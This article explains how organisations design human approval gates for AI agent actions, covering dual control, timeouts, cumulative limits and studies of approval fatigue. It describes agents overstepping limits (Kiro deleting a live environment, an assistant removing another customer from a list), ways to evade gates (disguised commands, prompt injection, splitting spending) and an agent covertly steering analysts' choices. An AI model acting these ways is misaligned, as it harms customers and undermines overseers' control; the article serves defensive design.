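# Human approval policies for AI agent actions: one approver or two, timeouts and waiting periods

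## What an approval policy for an AI agent decides

An approval policy for an AI agent specifies which of the agent's actions need a person's approval, how many people must approve, how long a request stays open, and whether any time must pass between one approval and the next. Organisations write these policies because agents now delete files, move money and change servers that customers depend on, and some of those actions are hard to undo.

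An agent, in this sense, is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. The model only produces text, so it can't delete a file by itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next step. The approval gate is the point between the call and its execution where the software around the model holds a proposed action until the policy or a person releases it. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, for example, each call passes through a series of checks before it runs. Any check can decide whether the call runs, pass it to the next check, or hand it to the developer's own code, which can ask someone.

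An approval request involves two roles. The requester is the agent together with the person on whose behalf it runs. An approver is a person entitled to approve or reject the request. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can access at all, which the operating system should limit, and when it must ask for approval. An approval policy covers only the second.

### Why the gate belongs outside the model

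The easy way to require approvals is to write "ask before you delete anything" into the model's instructions, but then only the model enforces the rule. Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found 14 that let people write policies for the agent. In 5 of those 14, the policy layer depends on the model's own compliance, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking the agent to promise good behaviour. A prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file that the model reads and follows as an instruction, can override such a policy directly.

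Claude Code, a coding agent, has both kinds of rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do, while the program around the model enforces the permission rules and controls what runs.

An older security term for this kind of gate is "reference monitor". In *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a reference monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. For an agent, that means the model can't edit the gate's rules and can reach the tool only through the gate.

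The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A Claude Code rule against commands that begin with `git push` (which uploads code to a shared repository) doesn't catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and points to operating-system limits on file and network access when the restriction has to hold. Someone auditing a gate should therefore check where passwords are stored, because an agent that has the production database's password can reach the database without going through the gate.

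### One request from proposal to outcome

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers requests permission to delete an old customer database, and the policy requires two approvals. The request can pass through eight states.

| State | What has happened | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has written the tool call and the gate is checking it against the policy | Executed, if the policy needs no person; rejected, if the policy forbids the action; otherwise pending |
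| Pending | The gate has stored the request and notified the approvers | Approved once, rejected, expired or cancelled |
| Approved once | One approver has agreed | Executed, if one is enough; otherwise approved twice, rejected, expired or cancelled |
| Approved twice | Two different people have agreed | Executed or cancelled |
| Executed | The tool has run | Nothing |
| Rejected | An approver or the policy has refused | Nothing |
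| Expired | The time limit has passed without enough approvals | Nothing |
| Cancelled | The requester has withdrawn the request | Nothing |

A simple yes-or-no design has no state for a request that has one approval but needs another. Sample code in *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, handles this by keeping a list of approvals so far and the number required. If the same user tries to approve a request twice, the code raises an error. Otherwise, it adds the approval to the list, then releases the action if there are enough approvals or leaves the request pending if there aren't.

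Anyone copying the sample should know that it never checks whether an approver is also the requester. It also accepts the approver's user ID from whatever program calls it, so one person could approve under two names unless the developer ties that ID to a real login.

The log needs separate entries for approval and execution, because a tool can fail after everyone has approved the action, and a record that ends at "approved" doesn't show whether the database was deleted. The log should also distinguish rejection from expiry. Both leave the database in place, but a rejection means someone decided against the action, while an expiry may only mean that nobody looked at the request. The audit table in Cloudflare's sample accepts only two values, approved and rejected, so an expired request would leave no row.

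An approval policy should block the action whenever an answer is missing or something breaks. Engineers call this failing closed. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes blocking the operation as the typical fallback when no reviewer responds in time.

### Blocking or asynchronous, one approver or two

With blocking (or synchronous) approval, the agent does nothing until the answer arrives. With asynchronous approval, the gate stores the request for somebody to answer later, and the agent does other work or shuts down in the meantime. The policy also sets how many people must approve, and any number can be combined with either kind of approval. Dual control requires two different people to approve before an action runs. Its general form is a quorum, M of N, which requires M approvals from a pool of N people entitled to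 approve.

| | One approver | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A developer at the keyboard lets a coding agent run a test command | Two engineers on an emergency call both confirm a switch to the backup data centre while the agent waits |
| Asynchronous | A manager approves an expense claim the next morning | Two finance officers release a large supplier payment, one before lunch and one after |

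Most people have seen the top-left case. A Claude Code permission prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a short list of answers. If the developer picks Yes, the command runs. If they pick No and add a comment, the program passes the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model continues. In the main conversation, a No without a comment stops the agent's turn.

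In Cloudflare's worked example, a request to approve an expense claim can wait for seven days without an agent having to keep running.

Teams seem to favor two of the four combinations: one approver with an agent that waits, and two approvers with an agent that doesn't. AWS's guidance suggests why. It recommends a simple confirmation prompt when the application's user is also the approver, and asynchronous workflows when the reviewers are separate people, particularly when several of them must agree over a long period. A user who is already watching the screen can answer in seconds, so stopping the agent delays it only briefly, and there is usually no second person in the session to ask. If someone else must agree, the software has to find and notify that person, and the wait can run to hours, which is longer than most teams will leave an agent idle.

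This is vendor advice plus some common sense. A count of real deployments would be better evidence, but the survey by Wang and colleagues doesn't provide one because it doesn't classify products by the number of approvers. The two less common combinations are still useful. Blocking dual control suits an emergency in which both approvers are already on the call, and a single asynchronous approver suits a decision that one expert can make, but not at that moment. A written policy should record the number of approvers separately from whether approval is blocking or asynchronous, so that a request doesn't get a second approver merely because it was queued.

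### The timeout and the waiting period

A policy can set a timeout and a waiting period for a request. The timeout is how long a request can wait for the approvals it needs before the gate closes it. By default, the agent then doesn't take the action, just as after a rejection, but the log shows the request as expired. The waiting period limits haste by setting how much time must pass after the first approval before a second one counts. The drawing shows both for the database request, with a timeout of four hours and a waiting period of 30 minutes, chosen only to make the drawing readable.

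```
09:00         09:40         10:10         10:25           13:00
|-------------|=============|-------------|...............|
request       first         second one    second          timeout:
opens         approval      can count     approval,       an open

action runs     request expires
              |<- waiting ->|
|<----------------------- timeout ----------------------->|
```

A second approval at 09:55 is too early and doesn't count. Let T be the timeout and t the time of the first approval, both measured from the opening of the request, and let W be the waiting period after the first approval. A second approval counts only between t + W and T, so the request can succeed only if t is no later than T − W. In the drawing, the latest time for a first approval is 12:30. After a first approval at 12:45, the request could only fail, and the approver wouldn't know unless the gate gave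 a warning. Some policies may instead restart the timeout at the first approval, which removes this problem but lengthens the longest possible wait.

### Where dual control comes from

Dual control is much older than software. Banks divide the keys or the combination of a vault between employees so that nobody can open it alone. Their payment systems use a version called maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another confirms it. The maker counts as one of the two people, but when an agent makes the request, dual control needs two human approvers. Nuclear weapons handling uses the strictest version. Each member of a US Minuteman missile crew can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the verification codes, and the slots for the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. NIST turned the practice into a written security control, dual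 authorization, aimed at insiders who might abuse their access. It suggests that organisations rotate the duty to make collusion harder, and that they weigh the risk of the control where public safety needs an immediate response. That risk is the reason for an emergency path, a logged procedure for acting without the usual approvals when delay would do harm. NIST's glossary entry for *dual authorization* also requires each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect procedure, which a system can't verify by counting approvals. Cloud providers now offer the M-of-N form as a service, such as Amazon's Multi-party approval.

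### How common run-time approval is in agent products

Asking a person for approval while the agent runs is now a standard feature. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production systems they studied (71%). Sixteen limited what the agent can reach, and 14 had written policies; mature products tend to combine all three. The prompts mostly cover a single command or call to an outside service, but a few products ask about something larger. Devin, a software-engineering agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. The most common choices are allow and deny, with an option to remember the answer, which turns one approval into a standing permission.

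The 71% is the share of products that offer the feature, not a measure of how often a person answers. The 21 systems, many of them coding tools, are not a random sample. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, engineering blogs and similar material, so they may have missed undisclosed mechanisms. Their statement that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to judge whether an action is safe may also be out of date. Anthropic's current documentation describes an "auto mode" for Claude Code in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, although rules requiring the program to ask a person still apply.

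Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of actual interactions between people and agents. According to a summary by the software vendor Cosmic, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, though that person did not necessarily approve each call in advance. The survey's figure is close to this only by coincidence, because the survey counts products rather than tool calls.

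### A running example

Comparing policies takes numbers, and the ones below belong to an invented company. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| State-changing actions the operations agent proposes per working day | 400 |
| Of these, routine | 380 |
| Of these, production changes that engineers can roll back | 16 |
| Of these, hard to undo | 4 |
| Share of the hard-to-undo actions that are harmful | 0.5% |
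| Loss from each harmful action that runs | $400,000 |
| People entitled to approve | 5 |
| Average time one of them takes to reply | 60 minutes |

In the example, 4 in 400 actions, or 1%, are hard to undo. According to Cosmic's summary of the Anthropic analysis, 0.8% of actions appear irreversible. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the example counts only actions that change something. If the agent also reads files and logs, its hard-to-undo share of all actions would be below 1%. The 0.5% and the $400,000 are round numbers not based on measurements, and a company that has its own figures should use those instead.

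Under these assumptions, there would be 4 × 0.005 = 0.02 harmful actions a day without approvals, or one every 50 working days, and the expected loss would be 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000 a day. If an approver lets through a share m of harmful requests (the miss rate), the expected loss is $8,000 × m a day, so an approver who misses half of them leaves an expected loss of $4,000 a day.

On about 98 days in 100, nothing harmful comes up. An approver who reviews only the four hard-to-undo requests each day sees 199 harmless ones for each harmful one. If the same person reviewed all 400 daily actions and the other 396 were harmless, only one request in 20,000 would be harmful. That encourages approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless.

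## Choosing which actions need one approver, two or none

A policy sorts the agent's actions in advance so that approvers don't receive many harmless requests. Whoever writes the policy lists what the agent can do, rates each action, and decides whether it needs no approval, one approver or two approvers, or is prohibited.

### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions should start from the tools and passwords the agent holds, because they determine what it can do if something goes wrong, whatever tasks people meant to give it. Listing each tool once is often too coarse. A tool that runs any command can restart a test server or wipe a disk, so the list needs a line for each kind of command and target. For example, deleting temporary files and deleting customer data should be separate entries.

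Each action then gets a rating for reversibility, size of loss and who is affected. Reversibility means whether someone could undo the action, and how long that would take. A team that has never restored a backup shouldn't assume it can. An action that removes the means of undoing other actions needs the same rating as the worst action it would make permanent. Otherwise the agent could switch off backups, rated as a harmless and reversible change, and then delete a database that was rated recoverable only because backups existed.

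The loss rating should use the worst plausible outcome. Deleting a database that seems unused usually does no harm, but the approval is meant to catch the cases where somebody still uses it.

An approval policy needs to rate who an action affects separately from how much money could be lost, because even a small loss can fall on someone who never agreed to the risk. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. A policy that considered only dollars would probably have allowed the removal.

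The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is hard to rate for a new agent because there is no failure data yet, so a team might leave it out at first and add it after collecting a few months of logs.

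Each action's ratings go through a short series of checks, and the first check that applies determines the action's treatment. The dollar limits below are assumptions for the invented company.

| Check, in this order | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Would it change the agent's own permissions, the approval rules or the audit log? | Prohibited | Giving itself an administrator role |
| Is it hard to undo, with a worst-case loss above $50,000? | Two approvers | Deleting an old customer database |
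| Is it hard to undo, could it cost more than $1,000, or could it affect anyone outside the requester's team? | One approver | Changing the settings of a live web server |
| None of these | No approval, but a log entry | Restarting a test server |

The gate should reject any action that isn't on the list and alert the policy's owner, so that an unforeseen action doesn't end up in the last row. The second row is provisional too, because whether a second approver is worth the delay depends on how much the first one misses.

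### What AWS and the six agencies ask for

AWS's baseline has three levels. The agent can read without approval. A low-risk write, meaning a minor change to data or settings, needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, but this can be several reviewers, a single reviewer or an out-of-band check (one made through a separate channel, such as a phone call), so the baseline never requires two approvers.

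AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, another page in the same collection, requires approval only for high-risk or irreversible actions. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, and medium-risk actions run while the operator gets a notice. The difference is large for an agent that makes many small changes. In the running example, the baseline would require a person to approve all 400 daily actions, because every one of them changes something, while the tiered scheme would require approval for only the 4 that are hard to undo. AWS warns that reviewers start to rubber-stamp when everything is sent to them, so a team that adopts the baseline will need some way to exempt routine changes.

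The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that no agent carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval, but they never ask for two approvers. They suggest checkpoints for actions such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also say that requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a human has reviewed them, which is less strict than the prohibition in the table above. Under their guidance, agents may not modify their own privileges at all.

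The agencies' closest recommendation to dual control is "consensus controls". They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that high-stakes actions also get human approval, but they don't say from how many people. Extra agents are a doubtful substitute for a second person, because several copies of one model could all make the same mistake when reading the same planted text. The agencies also warn that a single compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

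The agencies' document is non-binding advice. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which few operations teams will follow strictly. Taken literally, that would rule out the agent in the running example, or at least its 4 hard-to-undo actions. NIST's control on dual authorization is a better written authority for requiring two approvers.

### Why fixed rules should do the sorting

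AWS advises against relying on a language model to judge the risk of a proposed action if that model has read the same untrusted content as the agent. For example, an attacker might write in a support ticket that the customer table holds only test data and that deleting it is routine. If the ticket misleads the agent into proposing the deletion, it may also mislead a model that reads it to judge the risk.

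A fixed rule sets the number of approvals based on the tool's name and target in the call, without using the ticket's text. For example, it requires two approvals for a call that deletes a table on the production database. The rule always gives the same result for the same call, so an auditor can check it by running a list of test calls through it.

AWS allows a model's assessment as an optional input, provided that fixed logic rechecks it. One safe way to combine them is to let the model make an action's approval requirements stricter but never looser. A fooled model then can't remove an approval that the rules require. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and they recommend a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy as one safeguard among several.

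Fixed rules can check only what appears in the call, and a free-form command can hide what it does, as the disguised `git push` showed. The remedy is to give the agent narrow tools. If a tool deletes one customer record and takes only the record's number as input, a rule for it is easy to write and hard to evade. The rules must also run on every call. The agencies describe attackers exploiting an "allow" decision that a system made once at startup and never rechecked.

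### Cumulative limits

If a spending limit applies only to single actions, an agent can exceed it in total by taking many small ones. Suppose the agent may add servers without approval because each costs $400 a day, under the $1,000 limit, and can be shut down at any time. If it adds 200, the company pays $80,000 a day and nobody has seen a request. This could happen without an attacker, since an agent told to keep a website fast might add the servers in good faith.

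A cumulative limit closes the gap by counting. Let x be the size of the proposed action, s the limit for a single action, C the cumulative limit, and S the total that the agent has already run up without approval in the past 24 hours. The action goes ahead without a person only if

x ≤ s and S + x ≤ C.

If C is $5,000 (another assumption), the agent can add 12 servers for $4,800 without approval. A thirteenth would bring the total to $5,200, so the agent must wait for an approver before adding it. The agent can't commit more than C in any 24 hours without approval, even if it splits the work into many small actions.

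Some details decide whether the limit holds in practice:

- The window should roll. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can use up the whole limit at 23:59 and again two minutes later.
- Agents that work for the same person should share one count, because some agents can start sub-agents, and ten sub-agents with separate counts have ten times the limit.
- The gate must add an action to the total when it releases the action, before the tool finishes. Otherwise two calls that arrive together can both pass on the old total.
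- The approver needs to see the running total. A request for one $400 server looks harmless, and a request that would take the day's spending to $5,200 may not.

Money is only one thing to count. For other actions the right unit is records deleted, messages sent or machines restarted.

There is little published support for such limits. AWS lists request frequency among the signals a risk classifier should use, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones. Neither describes a cap on a running total, so the case for one rests on the arithmetic. A cap also does not catch harmful combinations of different actions, such as switching off the backups before a deletion, which can be handled only through the ratings.

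### Standing permissions for repeated actions

If the system remembers an approval, approvers don't have to release the same harmless action repeatedly. AWS calls this standing permission a persistent trust grant and accepts it for routine work, noting that human judgment then happens when the permission is granted instead of when the action is taken. The person granting it therefore has to judge actions that haven't been proposed yet.

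AWS therefore wants each grant tied to a specific command, form of input or resource, such as "Restart any of these five web servers". It says nobody should issue a wildcard grant, such as "Restart anything", because that removes human oversight from a whole class of operations. Higher-risk actions should either be ineligible for grants or need fresh confirmation at set intervals, and the company must be able to audit and revoke every grant.

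Grants also become outdated. In an invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. An expiry date on every grant would reduce that exposure. Counting the actions a grant covers towards the cumulative limit would also help, since a permission to restart five servers probably wasn't meant to cover 300 restarts in an hour.

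### The Kiro case

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in which an AI agent changed a live system without a second person's approval. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025 engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. Amazon employees also told the newspaper of another incident involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

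In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed what it called a brief interruption to a user's mistake in configuring access, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS entirely false. A spokesperson later said this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*.

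TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. So the dispute is mostly about blame and scale, and the two accounts of how the change got through are fairly consistent. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required one. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Together, these accounts suggest that the role could change the live system directly, that Kiro acted with the engineer's role, and that no control between Kiro and the system required a colleague's approval. Amazon hasn't published its internal review, so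 the exact configuration remains unknown.

Amazon also stressed that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. That default wouldn't have supplied the missing approval, because the engineer who started Kiro also answers its prompt, and that engineer is part of the requester. Neither of the two modes AWS describes for Kiro would have brought in a second person. In the supervised mode the user reviews each action, and in "autopilot" Kiro has full autonomy.

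After the incident, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that the cause was simply user error. That seems unfair to Amazon, because a second reviewer is a good defence against user error. The Stack makes the more useful complaint that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the new rule covers access by an agent.

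A company usually writes its two-person rule for people. Engineers must get a colleague's review before they change production, and their review tool enforces this. An agent with an engineer's permissions can bypass the review by going directly to the production system, even though nobody has exempted it from the rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that governance designed for human actors doesn't always carry over to agents, and they recommend that developers give each agent its own identity, with its own keys. The company can then distinguish the agent from the engineer, both at the approval gate and in the log. The rule should name the action ("deleting a production environment needs two approvals, whoever asks") and be enforced at the system it protects.

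Amazon's retail arm seems to have moved in that direction a few months later. After outages in March 2026, in one of which it lost 6.3 million orders, it began a 90-day programme that requires two people to review changes to about 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal documents. According to the documents, that outage resulted from a production change deployed outside the formal approval process. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The report and the denial can both be true, because the reported rule depends on which system a change affects, not on whether an AI tool helped to write it.

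### Sorting the running example

Under the checks in the table, the invented company's 380 routine actions need no approval, subject to cumulative limits. The 16 production changes that engineers can roll back need one approver each, because customers could notice them. The 4 hard-to-undo actions carry a possible loss of $400,000 and need two approvers.

If n₁ requests a day need one approval, n₂ need two, and N people share the work equally, each person makes (n₁ + 2n₂)/N decisions a day. In the example, this is (16 + 8)/5 = 4.8. The table compares this with other policies, with all figures calculated from the example's assumptions.

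| Policy | Requests per day | Decisions per day | Decisions per approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvers for all 400 actions | 400 | 800 | 160 |
| One approver for all 400 actions | 400 | 400 | 80 |
| Sorted: none for 380, one for 16, two for 4 | 20 | 24 | 4.8 |
| One approver for the 4 hard-to-undo actions, none for the rest | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |

At an assumed three minutes per decision, 80 decisions take four hours of each person's day, and the 4.8 left after sorting take about a quarter of an hour. The 4.8 figure is a little optimistic, because if one of the five people started the agent, that person can't approve its requests and the other four make 6 decisions each. A cumulative limit so tight that it stopped 5% of the routine actions would also add 19 requests a day and nearly double the total.

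The 16 production changes are most of the requests approvers see. If all of them are harmless, including them lowers the share of harmful requests from one in 200 to one in 1,000. A team that trusts its rollbacks could let the 16 run with only a notice to the operator, as in AWS's scheme, so its approvers can concentrate on the other requests.

Misclassifying actions can cost more than inattentive approvers do. Suppose the rules treat one of the 4 hard-to-undo actions each day as routine. That action carries a quarter of the $8,000 expected daily loss, or $2,000, and no approver sees it. Even if approvers catch every harmful action they see, the company can expect to lose as much as if they had reviewed all four and missed a quarter of the harmful ones. Someone should therefore review a sample of the actions that ran without approval, as well as those that people approved.

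## Single-approver approval that blocks the agent

In the invented company, 16 production changes a day each need one approver. The simplest way to get that approval is to stop the agent until somebody answers.

The program around the model doesn't run the model again until the approver answers the request. The model then continues from the same point with either the tool's result or the refusal. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in Claude Code that works like this for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

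An approver who answers within a minute is judging the system in its current state, because the agent has changed nothing since it made the request. A user who has followed the session also still remembers the task. If the answer takes an hour, the approver's information is more likely to be out of date, because other people can change the same server in the meantime.

The log also has one name beside the decision, so it is clear who is accountable. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches to checking each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," the engineer says in Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, Anthropic's collection of customer stories.

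Blocking is also easier to build, because the request can stay in the running program's memory. If the program crashes, the request disappears and the action doesn't run, so the gate fails closed without extra code. A request that someone will answer tomorrow needs a stored record, a way to restart the agent, and a check that the action still makes sense.

### What the waiting costs

Blocking approval depends on having an approver already at the keyboard. With the example's assumed reply time of 60 minutes, 16 blocking requests would keep a single agent idle for 16 hours, longer than a working day. If an engineer at the keyboard answered each request in an assumed 30 seconds, the agent would wait 8 minutes in total.

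Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* That figure includes waiting for instructions and feedback, so the share spent waiting for approvals must be smaller. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little because the model isn't running, so the main harm from waiting is that work arrives late.

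The interruptions also take up the approver's time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. One interviewee felt that the prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". The agent waits until the approver answers, which also puts pressure on the approver to answer quickly, and Salerno and colleagues list time pressure as one factor in how closely people oversee an agent. In the survey, 20.6% said they approve requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The second figure is probably too low, since people were reporting on themselves.

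Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Users also seem to skip approval more as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching the work instead of approving each step. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that is editing code, but it doesn't help when a deletion takes one second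 and the user has no time to interrupt.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Approval fatigue is hard to measure from ordinary logs because nobody knows how many of the approved requests were harmful. Anthropic avoided this problem in a study published in August 2026 by planting a harmful request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

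The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Approval fatigue would explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The 17% is more worrying for anyone who hopes to solve the problem by sending fewer requests, because those testers had seen few prompts and still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

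### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. That rate alone is little evidence of how well users review requests, because even a perfect approver would approve 99.5% of requests if one in 200 were harmful, as the running example assumes for hard-to-undo actions. Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

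The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Inattention doesn't explain the whole gap, because a plan can be wrong in many harmless ways, and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers a different design. But it's hard to object to a plan without reading some of it, so users of the same product do seem to read some of the requests they get.

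Plans are rarer than command prompts, but one plan can cover dozens of commands, and it describes the intended result in words. Wang and colleagues found that approvers get the most information from plans and previews of file changes, and the least from a raw command on a single line, which is the most common prompt in production products.

Even a careful approver may not be able to tell what a raw command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code is in that script. Another 80 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

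A survey of 203 developers also suggests that the form of a request matters. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, as do 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. But developers who inspect diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it's also possible that careful people simply prefer diffs.

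A policy should therefore ask for approval less often and show the approver what the action will do. A request to delete a database should show the database's name, the number of records, when anyone last used it, and whether a tested backup exists. The approval gate should collect these facts itself, because the agent may have misunderstood what it is deleting. Approving a plan can replace many separate approvals of reversible steps. An action that is hard to undo should still get its own request when the agent reaches it, because the details may have changed since the plan was approved.

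### An experiment with rules written in advance

Users could also cut the number of requests by writing rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the US who don't work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

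| Condition | People | Who decided | Prompts per person | Beyond-task requests approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | The participant, every time | 18 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| Automated review | 44 | A model allowed 8 actions and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 beyond the task | 10 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| User-written policy | 35 | The participant's own rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 on average | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

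Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task.

The policy group approved more at run time, but Yan warns that the experiment doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless afterwards. People in that group saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them. Someone who strongly objected to an action could rule it out with "never", and that refusal doesn't appear among the 199 prompts. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't identify what caused the difference.

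But the missing refusals don't account for the whole gap. If we also count the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 148 of 245 beyond-task actions (60.4%) went ahead in the policy group, against 40.3% when people approved each action. This compares whole designs rather than single features, and Yan recruited some of the policy group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without those people. Policy writers can still conclude that an "ask" rule blocks an action only if the person refuses, so a policy should prohibit any action that nobody should ever approve.

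The people who approved each action refused about 60% of the beyond-task requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language with the recipient or the amount, and their only task was to supervise. More than a third of the requests went beyond the task, so saying no was a normal part of the work. Some requests were also worse than others. Of these people, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The studies are too different to tell which of these factors mattered most.

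### Do the results apply to rare, high-impact requests?

If five people share the 4 hard-to-undo requests in the running example, each sees less than one a day, so nobody gets close to 50 prompts in a session. But at the assumed rate of one harmful request in 200, each person would see a harmful one only about once in 250 working days, which is long enough to get used to approving requests.

They are likely to do better than Anthropic's testers, who weren't working on their own systems and had no customers to lose. An engineer who would have to repair the database has more reason to read the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents say they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully.

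But people aren't always as cautious as they say they are. Yan asked participants beforehand what the assistant should never do. Their rules later triggered approval prompts for 56 such actions, and participants approved 24 of them. Working on important systems doesn't guarantee caution either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who work on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

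An agent may sway expert approvers even when they make only a few decisions. In an Anthropic experiment described in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 experienced analysts each made four choices of method while working with an agent. Without telling the analysts, Anthropic had instructed the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options. They picked the agent's option 86% of the time, where about 50% would suggest no influence. Analysts who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60% of cases. The experiment covered only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes, and because both options were defensible, the 86% doesn't measure how often approvers miss an agent's mistakes. The result is still a reason to keep the agent's argument for an action separate from the facts in a request.

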